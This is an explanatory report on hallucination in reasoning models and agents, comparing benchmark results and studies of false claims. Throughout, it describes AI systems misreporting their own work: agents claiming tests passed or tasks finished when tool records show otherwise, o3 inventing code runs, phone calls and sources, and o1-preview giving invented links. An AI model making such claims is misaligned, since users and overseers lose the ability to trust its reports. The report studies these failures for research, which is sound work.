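# Hallucination and Fabricated Claims of Action in Reasoning Models and AI Agents

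## Kinds of false claims made by reasoning models and agents

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The models' output sometimes contains false or unsupported statements presented as fact, which researchers call hallucination. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that seems coherent and plausible but conflicts with the input, the context or the facts.

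Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and agents use software tools to carry out tasks. These newer systems still get facts about the world wrong, and they also give false accounts of their own work. For example, a coding agent may report that it ran a program's tests when it never ran them.

### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model's context is the text available to it at any moment, including what it has already written.

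A reasoning model works through a problem in a chain of thought before it writes the answer. Wang and colleagues write this as *T, A = M(x, C)*, where the model *M* takes a prompt *x* and a context *C* and produces thoughts *T* and an answer *A*. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, the thoughts can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought and offers a summary instead. In the guide's example of a multi-turn conversation, the system keeps the questions and answers but discards the reasoning after each turn.

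Developers instil this habit largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which scores only the final result of an attempt and not the steps. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The checker compared mathematics answers with the correct ones and ran the model's code against test cases. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer. Developers can instead use a process reward, which scores individual steps. An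 earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the team avoided using neural networks to grade either steps or results in reasoning tasks, because models under training learn to exploit such graders. OpenAI also trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Under a pure outcome reward, a false statement in the reasoning does not reduce the model's reward if the final answer is right, which is one reason researchers suspect that this training encourages fabrication.

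### How an agent works

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a program that reads files. The model only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives the details of the request in a fixed format. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the operation and adds the resulting text, the tool output, to the context. The model then writes another call or a closing message.

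*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each turn ends with a final report to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which stops the loop. The model generates this report token by token, like the rest of its output, and no step in the loop Bolin describes compares it with the tool outputs.

A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which report back. A deep research agent searches and reads many sources, then writes a long report with citations.

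### Four faults in one invented run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a program's tests and to save a summary of the file design.md as summary.txt. The model writes a call to start the tests. The harness returns "command not found", because the computer lacks the testing software. The model then writes a call to read the first 100 lines of design.md, which has 600, and the harness returns them. The model makes no more calls and writes a final report with these four statements:

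| Statement in the final report | Fault | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Code 404 is the standard web code for an overloaded server." | False fact | The published web standard, in which 404 means "not found" |
| "I read design.md from beginning to end." | Fabricated claim of action | The list of tool calls, with a single call for lines 1 to 100 |
| "Test output: 42 passed in 3.1 seconds." | Fabricated tool output | The text the harness returned: "command not found" |
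| "The summary is in summary.txt, so both jobs are done." | False completion claim | The folder, which contains no such file |

A checker has to look outside the run to catch the false fact. The trajectory may even support the error, if design.md misstates the meaning of the code and the model repeats it. The checker can test the claim about reading only with the details of each call as well as its name, since a call to read part of a file looks much like a call to read all of it. For the invented test result, the checker needs the harness's own copy of the output, because the model's account of it is in doubt.

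A completion claim can be false even when every statement about actions is true. For example, a model might call a tool to save a summary, and the harness might report success but put the file in the wrong folder. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the system the agent worked in. In its example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", which is true only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

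Agents often make several kinds of false claim in the same run. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on 224 tasks in office software. One task asks for a new "hub", a kind of shared collection, containing the evaluation files from a certain folder. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without documentation for the software, found eight files and tried to add them to a hub it had never created. The service returned empty values, but the model still reported in its final message that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. Readers cannot tell from the wording of such a message whether it is true. The run scored 0 out of 8. With documentation, the same model did all three things and scored 8 out of 8.

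An agent can also falsely claim to have finished a task after doing most of it correctly. In another *Agent-Diff* run, which scored 87.5%, the model gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, skipped that step, carried out the others and reported that everything was complete.

Many researchers use "hallucination" for a wider set of failures than these four. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) applies the word to fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of an agent's work. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines a hallucination as a wrong action that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent can currently observe; not all wrong actions qualify. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) comes closer to the distinction in the table. It classifies claims that contradict the data as "factual" hallucinations, and claims to have completed a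 step that is absent from the trace as "procedural" ones, along with skipped or reordered steps. An agent that acts outside its assigned role also counts as hallucinating, even if what it writes is correct. A single "hallucination rate" for agents can therefore mix false reports with mistakes in carrying out the task.

### Claims about one's own actions

When a model gets the meaning of code 404 wrong, the cause may be missing or mistaken information from its training. The claim about the 42 tests is different because the line "command not found" was in the context when the model wrote its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* between hallucinations, which researchers judge against the input or world knowledge, and overclaims, which the agent's own tool records contradict.

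The user is usually less able to spot a false claim. Many people read only the final report, and the log may contain hundreds of tool calls. Users also have little reason to check, since they delegated the task to avoid the work. Accurately reporting that the tests did not run would have been more useful than inventing a result. Such a report is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know or could not do the task.

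However, the evidence is not always in the context. When a Codex conversation grows too long, Bolin explains, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items representing it, which can omit details. A main agent that relies on a subagent may have only the subagent's own report of what it did. If the system has discarded the reasoning from an earlier turn, a model that describes that reasoning is reconstructing it. In these cases, a false report looks more like an ordinary factual error, even though it is about the agent's own work.

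The accuracy of an agent's claims about its actions is also separate from the quality of its work. An agent could guess the right answer to a sum and falsely report that it used a calculator. It could also accurately report that it ran every required test but misunderstand the results.

### Falsehood and intent

The model may have invented the line about 42 passing tests for any of several reasons. It may have mixed up two tool outputs. It may have produced the kind of closing message that programmers write, normally after running the tests. Or it may have written the line to deceive the user.

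Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, warn against taking words like "believe" and "deceive" literally when describing language models. They argue that a model continues text in the manner of its training data, so a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They still find it useful to distinguish making things up, saying something false in good faith, and deceiving deliberately, and they suggest how to tell these apart by behaviour. If regenerating an answer many times gives widely different versions, the model is making it up. If the answers barely vary, wrong information in the model is the likelier source. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but its story should change with what the listener knows. In their example, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer misleads one buyer about a car's age and another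 about its mileage. The paper mainly concerns models before any reinforcement learning, and they say it is unclear how such training affects their account.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the most serious charge, strategic deception, for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations and other false statements made without deceptive intent. The paper borrows a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door open, without considering its owner's beliefs. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To place a model on this scale, researchers have to vary the situation and check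 whether its behaviour changes with the listener's likely beliefs, which a single transcript rarely shows. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case an apparent lie is closer to an honest statement based on false premises.

Lying is a narrower charge. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) follows the philosopher Don Fallis in defining it as stating something one believes to be false. This definition doesn't require showing a motive, but it still requires showing what the model believes, which role-play complicates. The paper addresses this by comparing a statement with what the model asserts in its default role as an assistant.

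A model's chain of thought sometimes helps explain why it made a false claim. Halstead and Westover note that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done an impossible task, the cause could be hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deception. They found chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini that they interpreted as showing intentional deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets strict conditions for one label based on chains of thought. The reasoning must clearly support the conclusion that the model recognised the falsehood and then presented it as credible to a particular recipient. A remark in the reasoning that "the user wants a wrong answer" does not qualify. Smith and colleagues accept labels based on chains of thought for current models but doubt that such labels are a complete solution for future ones.

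Most studies of agents' reports set aside intent and measure only whether the statement is false. Smyth and colleagues state that their criterion requires no inference about intent. Similarly, "fabricated" in the table above means only that a claim doesn't match the record, whatever the cause.

### Types of evidence and their denominators

Researchers have gathered evidence on these false claims in different settings. Question-answering tests compare a model's answers with known facts and involve no actions. In test conversations, people ask a model to do something it cannot do, such as open a link without a browsing tool, and see what it claims. Experiments on agents cover a full trajectory of actions, and the experimenters may break a tool on purpose. Logs of real coding sessions show what ordinary users encounter, but they have no correct answers set in advance. AI companies test and monitor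 their own models and choose what to publish. Audits of deep research reports compare citations with their sources. Training experiments change the reward and measure the effect on the model's honesty, so they provide the most direct evidence about causes. Many of these studies rely partly on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and its mistakes affect the results.

The main difficulty in comparing the results is that the rate of false claims depends on which runs are counted. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, and in 409 of 1,140 runs (35.9%) the agent falsely claimed a complete review. An agent that opened every file could not make this false claim, and the same 409 cases are 52.8% of the 774 incomplete runs. The choice can also change which agent looks more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 made the false claim more often than Claude Fable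 5 across all runs (48% versus 39%), but less often across incomplete runs (64.0% versus 73.6%). The order reverses because Fable 5 left fewer reviews unfinished. The rate over all runs tells a user how often to expect a false report, while the rate over incomplete runs is the better guide to how an agent reports its own failures.

Abstention causes the same problem in question-answering tests. A model that answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 10 of them wrong has an error rate of 10% over all questions and 25% over those it answered.

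Other figures are shares of a set of problems. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour found in 20,574 coding sessions. That is a percentage of episodes, not of sessions, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report. Such a share can also fall just because other errors have become more common. *Agent-Diff* instead found hallucination in 36.8% of 3,955 runs, but its category includes false beliefs about the state of the software as well as false reports.

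Collections of user complaints are even harder to turn into a rate, because they leave out successful runs and false reports that nobody noticed. Users are least likely to notice a false report when it is convincing.

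## Question-answering tests of reasoning and non-reasoning models

Most of the evidence on whether reasoning models hallucinate more than other language models comes from question-answering tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, along with results showing that o3 unexpectedly hallucinated about twice as often as the older reasoning model o1 on one test of factual knowledge.

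### OpenAI's figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) published the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. SimpleQA has about four thousand questions with short factual answers. For each test, OpenAI reported an accuracy and a hallucination rate:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of questions answered | Errors among answers |
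|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 92% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 84% | 57% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 63% | 25% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 100% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 99% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 91% | 48% |

The last two columns are this report's calculations, not OpenAI's figures. The calculations treat both published rates as shares of all questions, which the system card doesn't specify. The share of questions answered is then the sum of the two rates, and the rest are abstentions.

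On PersonQA, o3 gave 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions than o1 because it answered more questions and a larger share of its answers were wrong. Each factor explains roughly half of the gap. At o1's error rate of 25%, o3's 92 answers would have included about 23 errors, seven more than o1 made, and the higher error rate accounts for the other ten. If the error rate is changed first and the number of answers second, about seven errors come from the error rate and ten from the extra answers.

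o3's higher error rate may reflect fewer abstentions rather than less knowledge, since it also gave 12 more correct answers per hundred questions than o1. A model that abstains less will usually attempt harder questions, which raises its error rate. If o3 had matched o1 on the 63 questions that o1 answered, its 29 extra answers would have included 12 correct ones and 17 errors. The published totals don't show whether this happened, but it would fit OpenAI's observation that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false. OpenAI said that explaining the results would take more research. It attributed o4-mini's poor score to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

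If the hallucination rate is instead a share of answered questions only, o3 answered about 88% of PersonQA questions and got 33% of those wrong, while o1 answered about 56% and got 16% of those wrong. The difference in error rates then explains more of the gap, but o3 still answered many more questions.

All three models are reasoning models, so the figures compare different generations and sizes. They don't show what happens when a developer trains an ordinary model to reason.

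### Accuracy before and after reasoning training

At about the same time, DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had improved on SimpleQA. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tried to explain the conflicting results by comparing each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart, where possible the model it was developed from. They tested both on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, an older quiz dataset. They removed the Wikipedia extracts that come with TriviaQA, so the models had to answer from memory.

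The study divides reasoning models into three groups by their training. Some first learn to imitate written examples of long reasoning, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Others skip the examples and go straight to reinforcement learning. The third group has only the imitation step, usually with examples written by a stronger model, which is known as distillation. Two pairs from each group show the range of results:

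| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
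| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B and its DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B and its DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models with the full training did better than their counterparts on both tests. All three models trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA, and two also did worse on SimpleQA. All five distilled models averaged between 0.4 and 9.6 points lower across the two tests. Wang and colleagues cite this study as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, which overlooks the four models with the full training.

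Yao and colleagues identified two kinds of failure in the wrong answers. In "flaw repetition", the model repeats the same faulty idea in different words and may run out of space before it answers. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. For example, one distilled model concluded in its chain of thought that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band, but gave Fred Hager as its answer. An LLM judge found flaw repetition in 17.8% of the wrong SimpleQA answers from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning, and mismatches in 4.6%. For the fully trained GLM-4-Z1-32B, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Most of the wrong answers showed neither pattern.

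The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and treated the share of responses giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, down from 0.146 for its base model. The gap rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for the distilled Qwen3-14B. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer correctly. The reported results are hard to interpret because nine of the ten classifier accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores.

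A larger limitation is that the study measures hallucination by accuracy alone. A model that answers "I don't know" scores the same as one that invents an answer, and so does a model that repeats itself until it reaches its output limit, even if its output contains nothing false. The results show that some kinds of reasoning training reduce the number of correct answers, but not how many of those answers were replaced by false statements.

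### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tests abstention more directly, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. For example, a dog's dose at 5 mg per kilogram can't be calculated without the dog's weight. The unanswerable mathematics and science problems are ordinary ones with everything before the final question deleted. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. An LLM judge classified responses as abstaining or not, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

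The study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were the distilled Llama 70B model in the table above and s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B. They abstained less than the ordinary models, by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science. They often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem. However, s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen on questions that had answers.

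Both of these reasoning models learned only by imitating long chains of thought. Models trained this way also lost accuracy in Yao and colleagues' study, so the 24% figure may not apply to models with the full training.

Kirichenko and colleagues found separate evidence about reinforcement learning in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the models learned from example responses and then from human preferences, but it got worse after the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions with checkable results. The researchers suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers affects how a model handles questions that have no correct answer. However, abstention on problems with missing information had already dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the training data contained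 few such problems.

The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave definite answers. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it also read the chains of thought. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asks models about things that don't exist. It recombines parts of real terms and names into 62,411 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and discards any that appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Anything a model asserts about an invented term or name counts as a hallucination. When asked where the Delta Air train crash took place, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

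The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked whether an invented term existed, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted it as real in only 2% to 4% of cases. When asked what the term meant, it did so in 41% to 55% of cases, depending on how much it reasoned. On the same question, the rate was 67% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 26% and 11% for the non-reasoning models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

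Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, and they cite Li and Ng's comparison of paired models as further support. Their own comparison is weak evidence for this. Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 87%, higher than any reasoning model they tested. They also didn't test the ordinary model from which DeepSeek built the distilled one. The Qwen 2.5 model they did test is less than a quarter of that model's size, and size can matter a great deal. The rate on questions about meaning rose from 26% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 51% for the 70-billion-parameter one, though neither had reasoning training. A low rate can also reflect general caution, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were more likely than most to abstain on real concepts too.

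### Thinking for longer

Reasoning training permanently changes a model, while the amount of thinking before an answer is a setting that users or developers can often adjust. One of the four fully trained pairs in Yao and colleagues' study tests this setting by comparing Qwen3-32B with and without a chain of thought. Turning reasoning on raised the model's accuracy from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA. Because the model had reasoning training in both modes, these gains show the benefit of thinking before answering rather than the effect of that training.

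More reasoning has had mixed effects on how models handle unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped s1.1's reasoning at various points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on ordinary problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. The distilled Llama model followed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

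In PhantomBench, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less when it reasoned more. Its hallucination rate fell from 55% at low effort to 41% at medium effort on questions about the meaning of invented terms, and from 73% to 44% on questions about a place. However, Jung and Gonen counted only runs that produced a final answer, and at medium effort the model often reached its token limit first. The excluded runs may have differed from the ones they counted.

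Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, varied the amount of reasoning in newer models. They used artificial settings in which a program knows the correct answer to every question. The gridworlds are small maps with objects, doors, fire and floods, which the model sees as text. The chess questions ask about a position or a long series of moves. The terminal questions ask about a log of commands that another agent ran on a computer. Any answer that contradicts the true state of the setting counts as a hallucination:

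| Questions | Model | Hallucination rate without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds, all | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% to 5.0% |
| Gridworlds, all | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.7% to 8.1% |
| Gridworlds, cause and effect | GPT-5.5 | 24.5% | 24.7% to 25.9% |
| Gridworlds, cause and effect | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 24.0% to 27.1% |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
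| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 3.4% to 5.9% |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% | 13.8% to 19.7% |

The ranges cover different reasoning budgets, and the chess figures are for a medium budget. In the gridworlds, reasoning had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's rate and slightly increased Sonnet's overall rate. Sonnet's increase was larger on questions about cause and effect, such as whether rising water will block a path before the character gets through. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

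Reasoning reduced errors in chess and the terminal logs, sometimes dramatically. Part of the improvement comes from ordinary problem-solving, since counting captures over dozens of moves takes work and HalluWorld treats a miscount as a hallucination. Models without reasoning also had only 256 tokens for their whole answer, while reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens to think. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the gap between the two groups on the terminal test as an upper bound on the real difference.

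Some terminal questions have no answer in the log, and the correct response is to say so. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without reasoning, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. There were only about a hundred such questions, so the drop at medium effort amounts to about four answers. Sonnet improved slightly with reasoning, from 58.7% to 64.4% at its highest setting. The best models in the main comparison, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave an unsupported answer to almost a quarter of these questions.

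The effect of longer thinking therefore varies more than the 2025 debate might suggest. Thinking longer helps most when the model can work out the answer from information it already has. In these studies, the clearest drops in abstention come from changes in training.

### Hallucination rates of current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. By this definition, o3's rate on PersonQA would be about 80% and o1's about 30%, under the same assumption as before.

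Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on the current version, at 4% each. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% that it didn't get right.

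The two Gemini models must have been wrong on no more than about 4% of all questions. Their net scores are no higher than 64, because Fable takes the top three places at different reasoning settings, so neither Gemini model can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Fable answers more questions correctly but also makes more errors, while the Gemini models abstain much more often. Users may prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Gemini if they can't.

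All of these flagship models can reason before answering, and two of them have the lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark. The broad claim that reasoning models hallucinate more no longer holds. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. The best score is now 67, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy, a change that lowers most models' scores.

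The pattern that o3 showed still appears between some successive models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the earlier version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, so a user would notice a much smaller change than the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate suggests. The two models had the same net score because the extra correct answers offset the extra wrong ones.

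Some of the Claude results also come from more than one model, because Anthropic's safety system can pass sensitive questions to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its main set of tests on Fable 5 in June, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks. Many of these were science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The current Fable 5.2 results also use this fallback.

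### Requirements for a clean comparison

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to give two copies of the same base model the same factual material and general training, and teach only one to reason at length. Otherwise, differences in what the models know can look like effects of reasoning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied models released by others and couldn't control the training data or the number of training steps. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but GLM-4-Z1-32B with one that had not.

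Both copies would also need the same freedom to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a system prompt (standing instructions) that described when not to answer, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often. A difference in instructions, or in how often the training examples include "I don't know", could therefore produce a gap between the copies that reasoning did not cause.

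The researchers could then test each copy with short and long reasoning under the same token limits. They would need to count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unfinished runs separately. Comparing error rates at the same level of abstention would also help. For example, o1 and o3 could each be limited to the 63% of PersonQA questions on which it was most confident. If o3 still made more errors, its tendency to answer more questions couldn't explain the difference.

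The Tülu 3 models come closest to this design, since each stage of training continues from the one before. However, the final stage introduced new practice problems at the same time as the reward for correct answers. Separating their effects would require training another copy of the model on the same problems without that reward.

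## Test conversations about code, links and files the model could not use

Test conversations examine a model's account of its own actions, whereas question-answering tests measure its knowledge. If a chatbot has no tools, any claim that it ran a program or read a page must be false, so evaluators don't need a log to prove it.

### Transluce's conversations with o3

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a version of o3 shortly before OpenAI released the model in April 2025. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that it often claimed to have taken actions for the user that it had not taken, then defended these claims at length when the user objected. This version regularly claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so.

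To measure this, Transluce used AI systems called investigator agents to play the user. The agents held 400 unguided conversations with each model and another 500 with guidance (2,000 for o3). A grader scored false claims of having used code on a scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models.

Transluce warns against generalising from the rates. Conversations that an investigator steers towards code do not represent what ordinary users ask. Comparing the models is more informative, because they all faced the same kind of investigator. However, an investigator bases each message on the model's last answer, so one false claim may lead to more questions that invite another.

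Some of the claimed actions were impossible for any chatbot. Seventy-one transcripts mention an external laptop. In one conversation, o3 said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

Another conversation shows how one false claim can lead to more. The user asks o3 for a calculation in modular arithmetic (17 modulo 5 is 2, the remainder when 17 is divided by 5), and o3 gives a wrong result. When the user questions it, o3 claims to have re-checked the number in three ways, then suggests that the user's setup is at fault. Finally it accepts that its number was wrong and attributes the error to mistyping the input.

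The apparent admission in the last message contains another fabrication, because o3 had no program to type the input into. The user now knows that the number is wrong but still has a false idea of where it came from. Transluce suggests that one cause of such stories is that o3 can't see its reasoning from earlier turns.

### Links, live data and programs

Chatbots made similar claims before reasoning models existed. *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (Willison, 2023) describes a test from March 2023, when ChatGPT couldn't open web pages. Willison asked it to summarise four news articles at made-up addresses. It declined two because the headlines in the addresses were absurd, including one that said Taylor Swift was secretly a panda. It declined a third, about Swift's support for science education, because the address contained the date March 2023, which it treated as a future date. When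 Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT wrote a convincing summary of the nonexistent article, taking the subject from the words in the address and making up the rest. The refusals were also misleading because they gave the impression that ChatGPT had looked for the articles.

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, found many such requests in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. These are logs of real use, but they work much like a test, because the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any tools. The researchers took 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, used language models to flag likely cases, and checked the flagged conversations by hand. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. The researchers then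 searched its replies for explicit refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". The four most common assumptions were:

| What the user expected | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a link or other live web source | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculating an answer like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing an image, plot, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% |

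Of the 450 conversations, 30.7% contained a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues didn't count fabrications, and not all the other conversations contained one, since the chatbot sometimes gave the user a script to run or added a warning to its answer. The refusal rate for images is high partly because the researchers left out conversations in which the user asked for a plot and seemed content with code that would draw one, which removed many cases without a refusal.

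The fabrications they did find were often specific. In one conversation, the chatbot said it had reviewed a particular file on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another, it claimed to have tested a program "against another website to ensure functionality". A user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. It wrote a program to find out and displayed the program's supposed output, two sets of four numbers. Both sets do add up to 389, but each includes a number that wasn't on the user's list.

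Users were more likely to repeat a request when they couldn't see it fail. Counting each internet address as one person, the researchers found that 26 of the 144 people who asked the chatbot to read links did so in more than one conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for images or other media asked again. Users could easily see that an image was missing, but an invented summary looked like a real one. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who got a refusal may instead have stopped using the chatbot and disappeared from the logs.

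Requests for current information caused the same problem. Six users asked for code that worked with the latest version of a software library. The chatbot mentioned its training cut-off date in three cases and gave no warning in the other three.

These models fabricated claims of action without the long reasoning training described earlier, so fabrication doesn't require that training. The training could still make fabrication more common, as Transluce's comparison suggests.

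Reasoning models added a new kind of evidence, because their chains of thought sometimes mention the missing ability. In September 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI's new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* reported an early example from o1-preview, which OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes as an early version of o1. OpenAI researchers had asked the model for a brownie recipe with online references. Its chain of thought included a statement that it couldn't open web addresses, but it gave the user invented links without mentioning this.

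After o3's release, users reported more extravagant claims, several of which Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. One user was looking for a place to eat oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have confirmed details about a café by making several phone calls within eight seconds. When another user asked for the source of a statistic about scholarships, o3 cited private chats and in-person conversations. These reports show that the released model also behaved this way with ordinary users, but not how often.

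### Missing images

The most systematic tests of newer models involve images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without the pictures. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The questions cover 20 categories, including medicine, geography and reading text in photographs. The researchers counted a response as a "mirage" if it described the absent image without expressing any doubt or acknowledging that it was only supposing. (The study is unrelated to MIRAGE-Bench, the test of agents mentioned earlier.)

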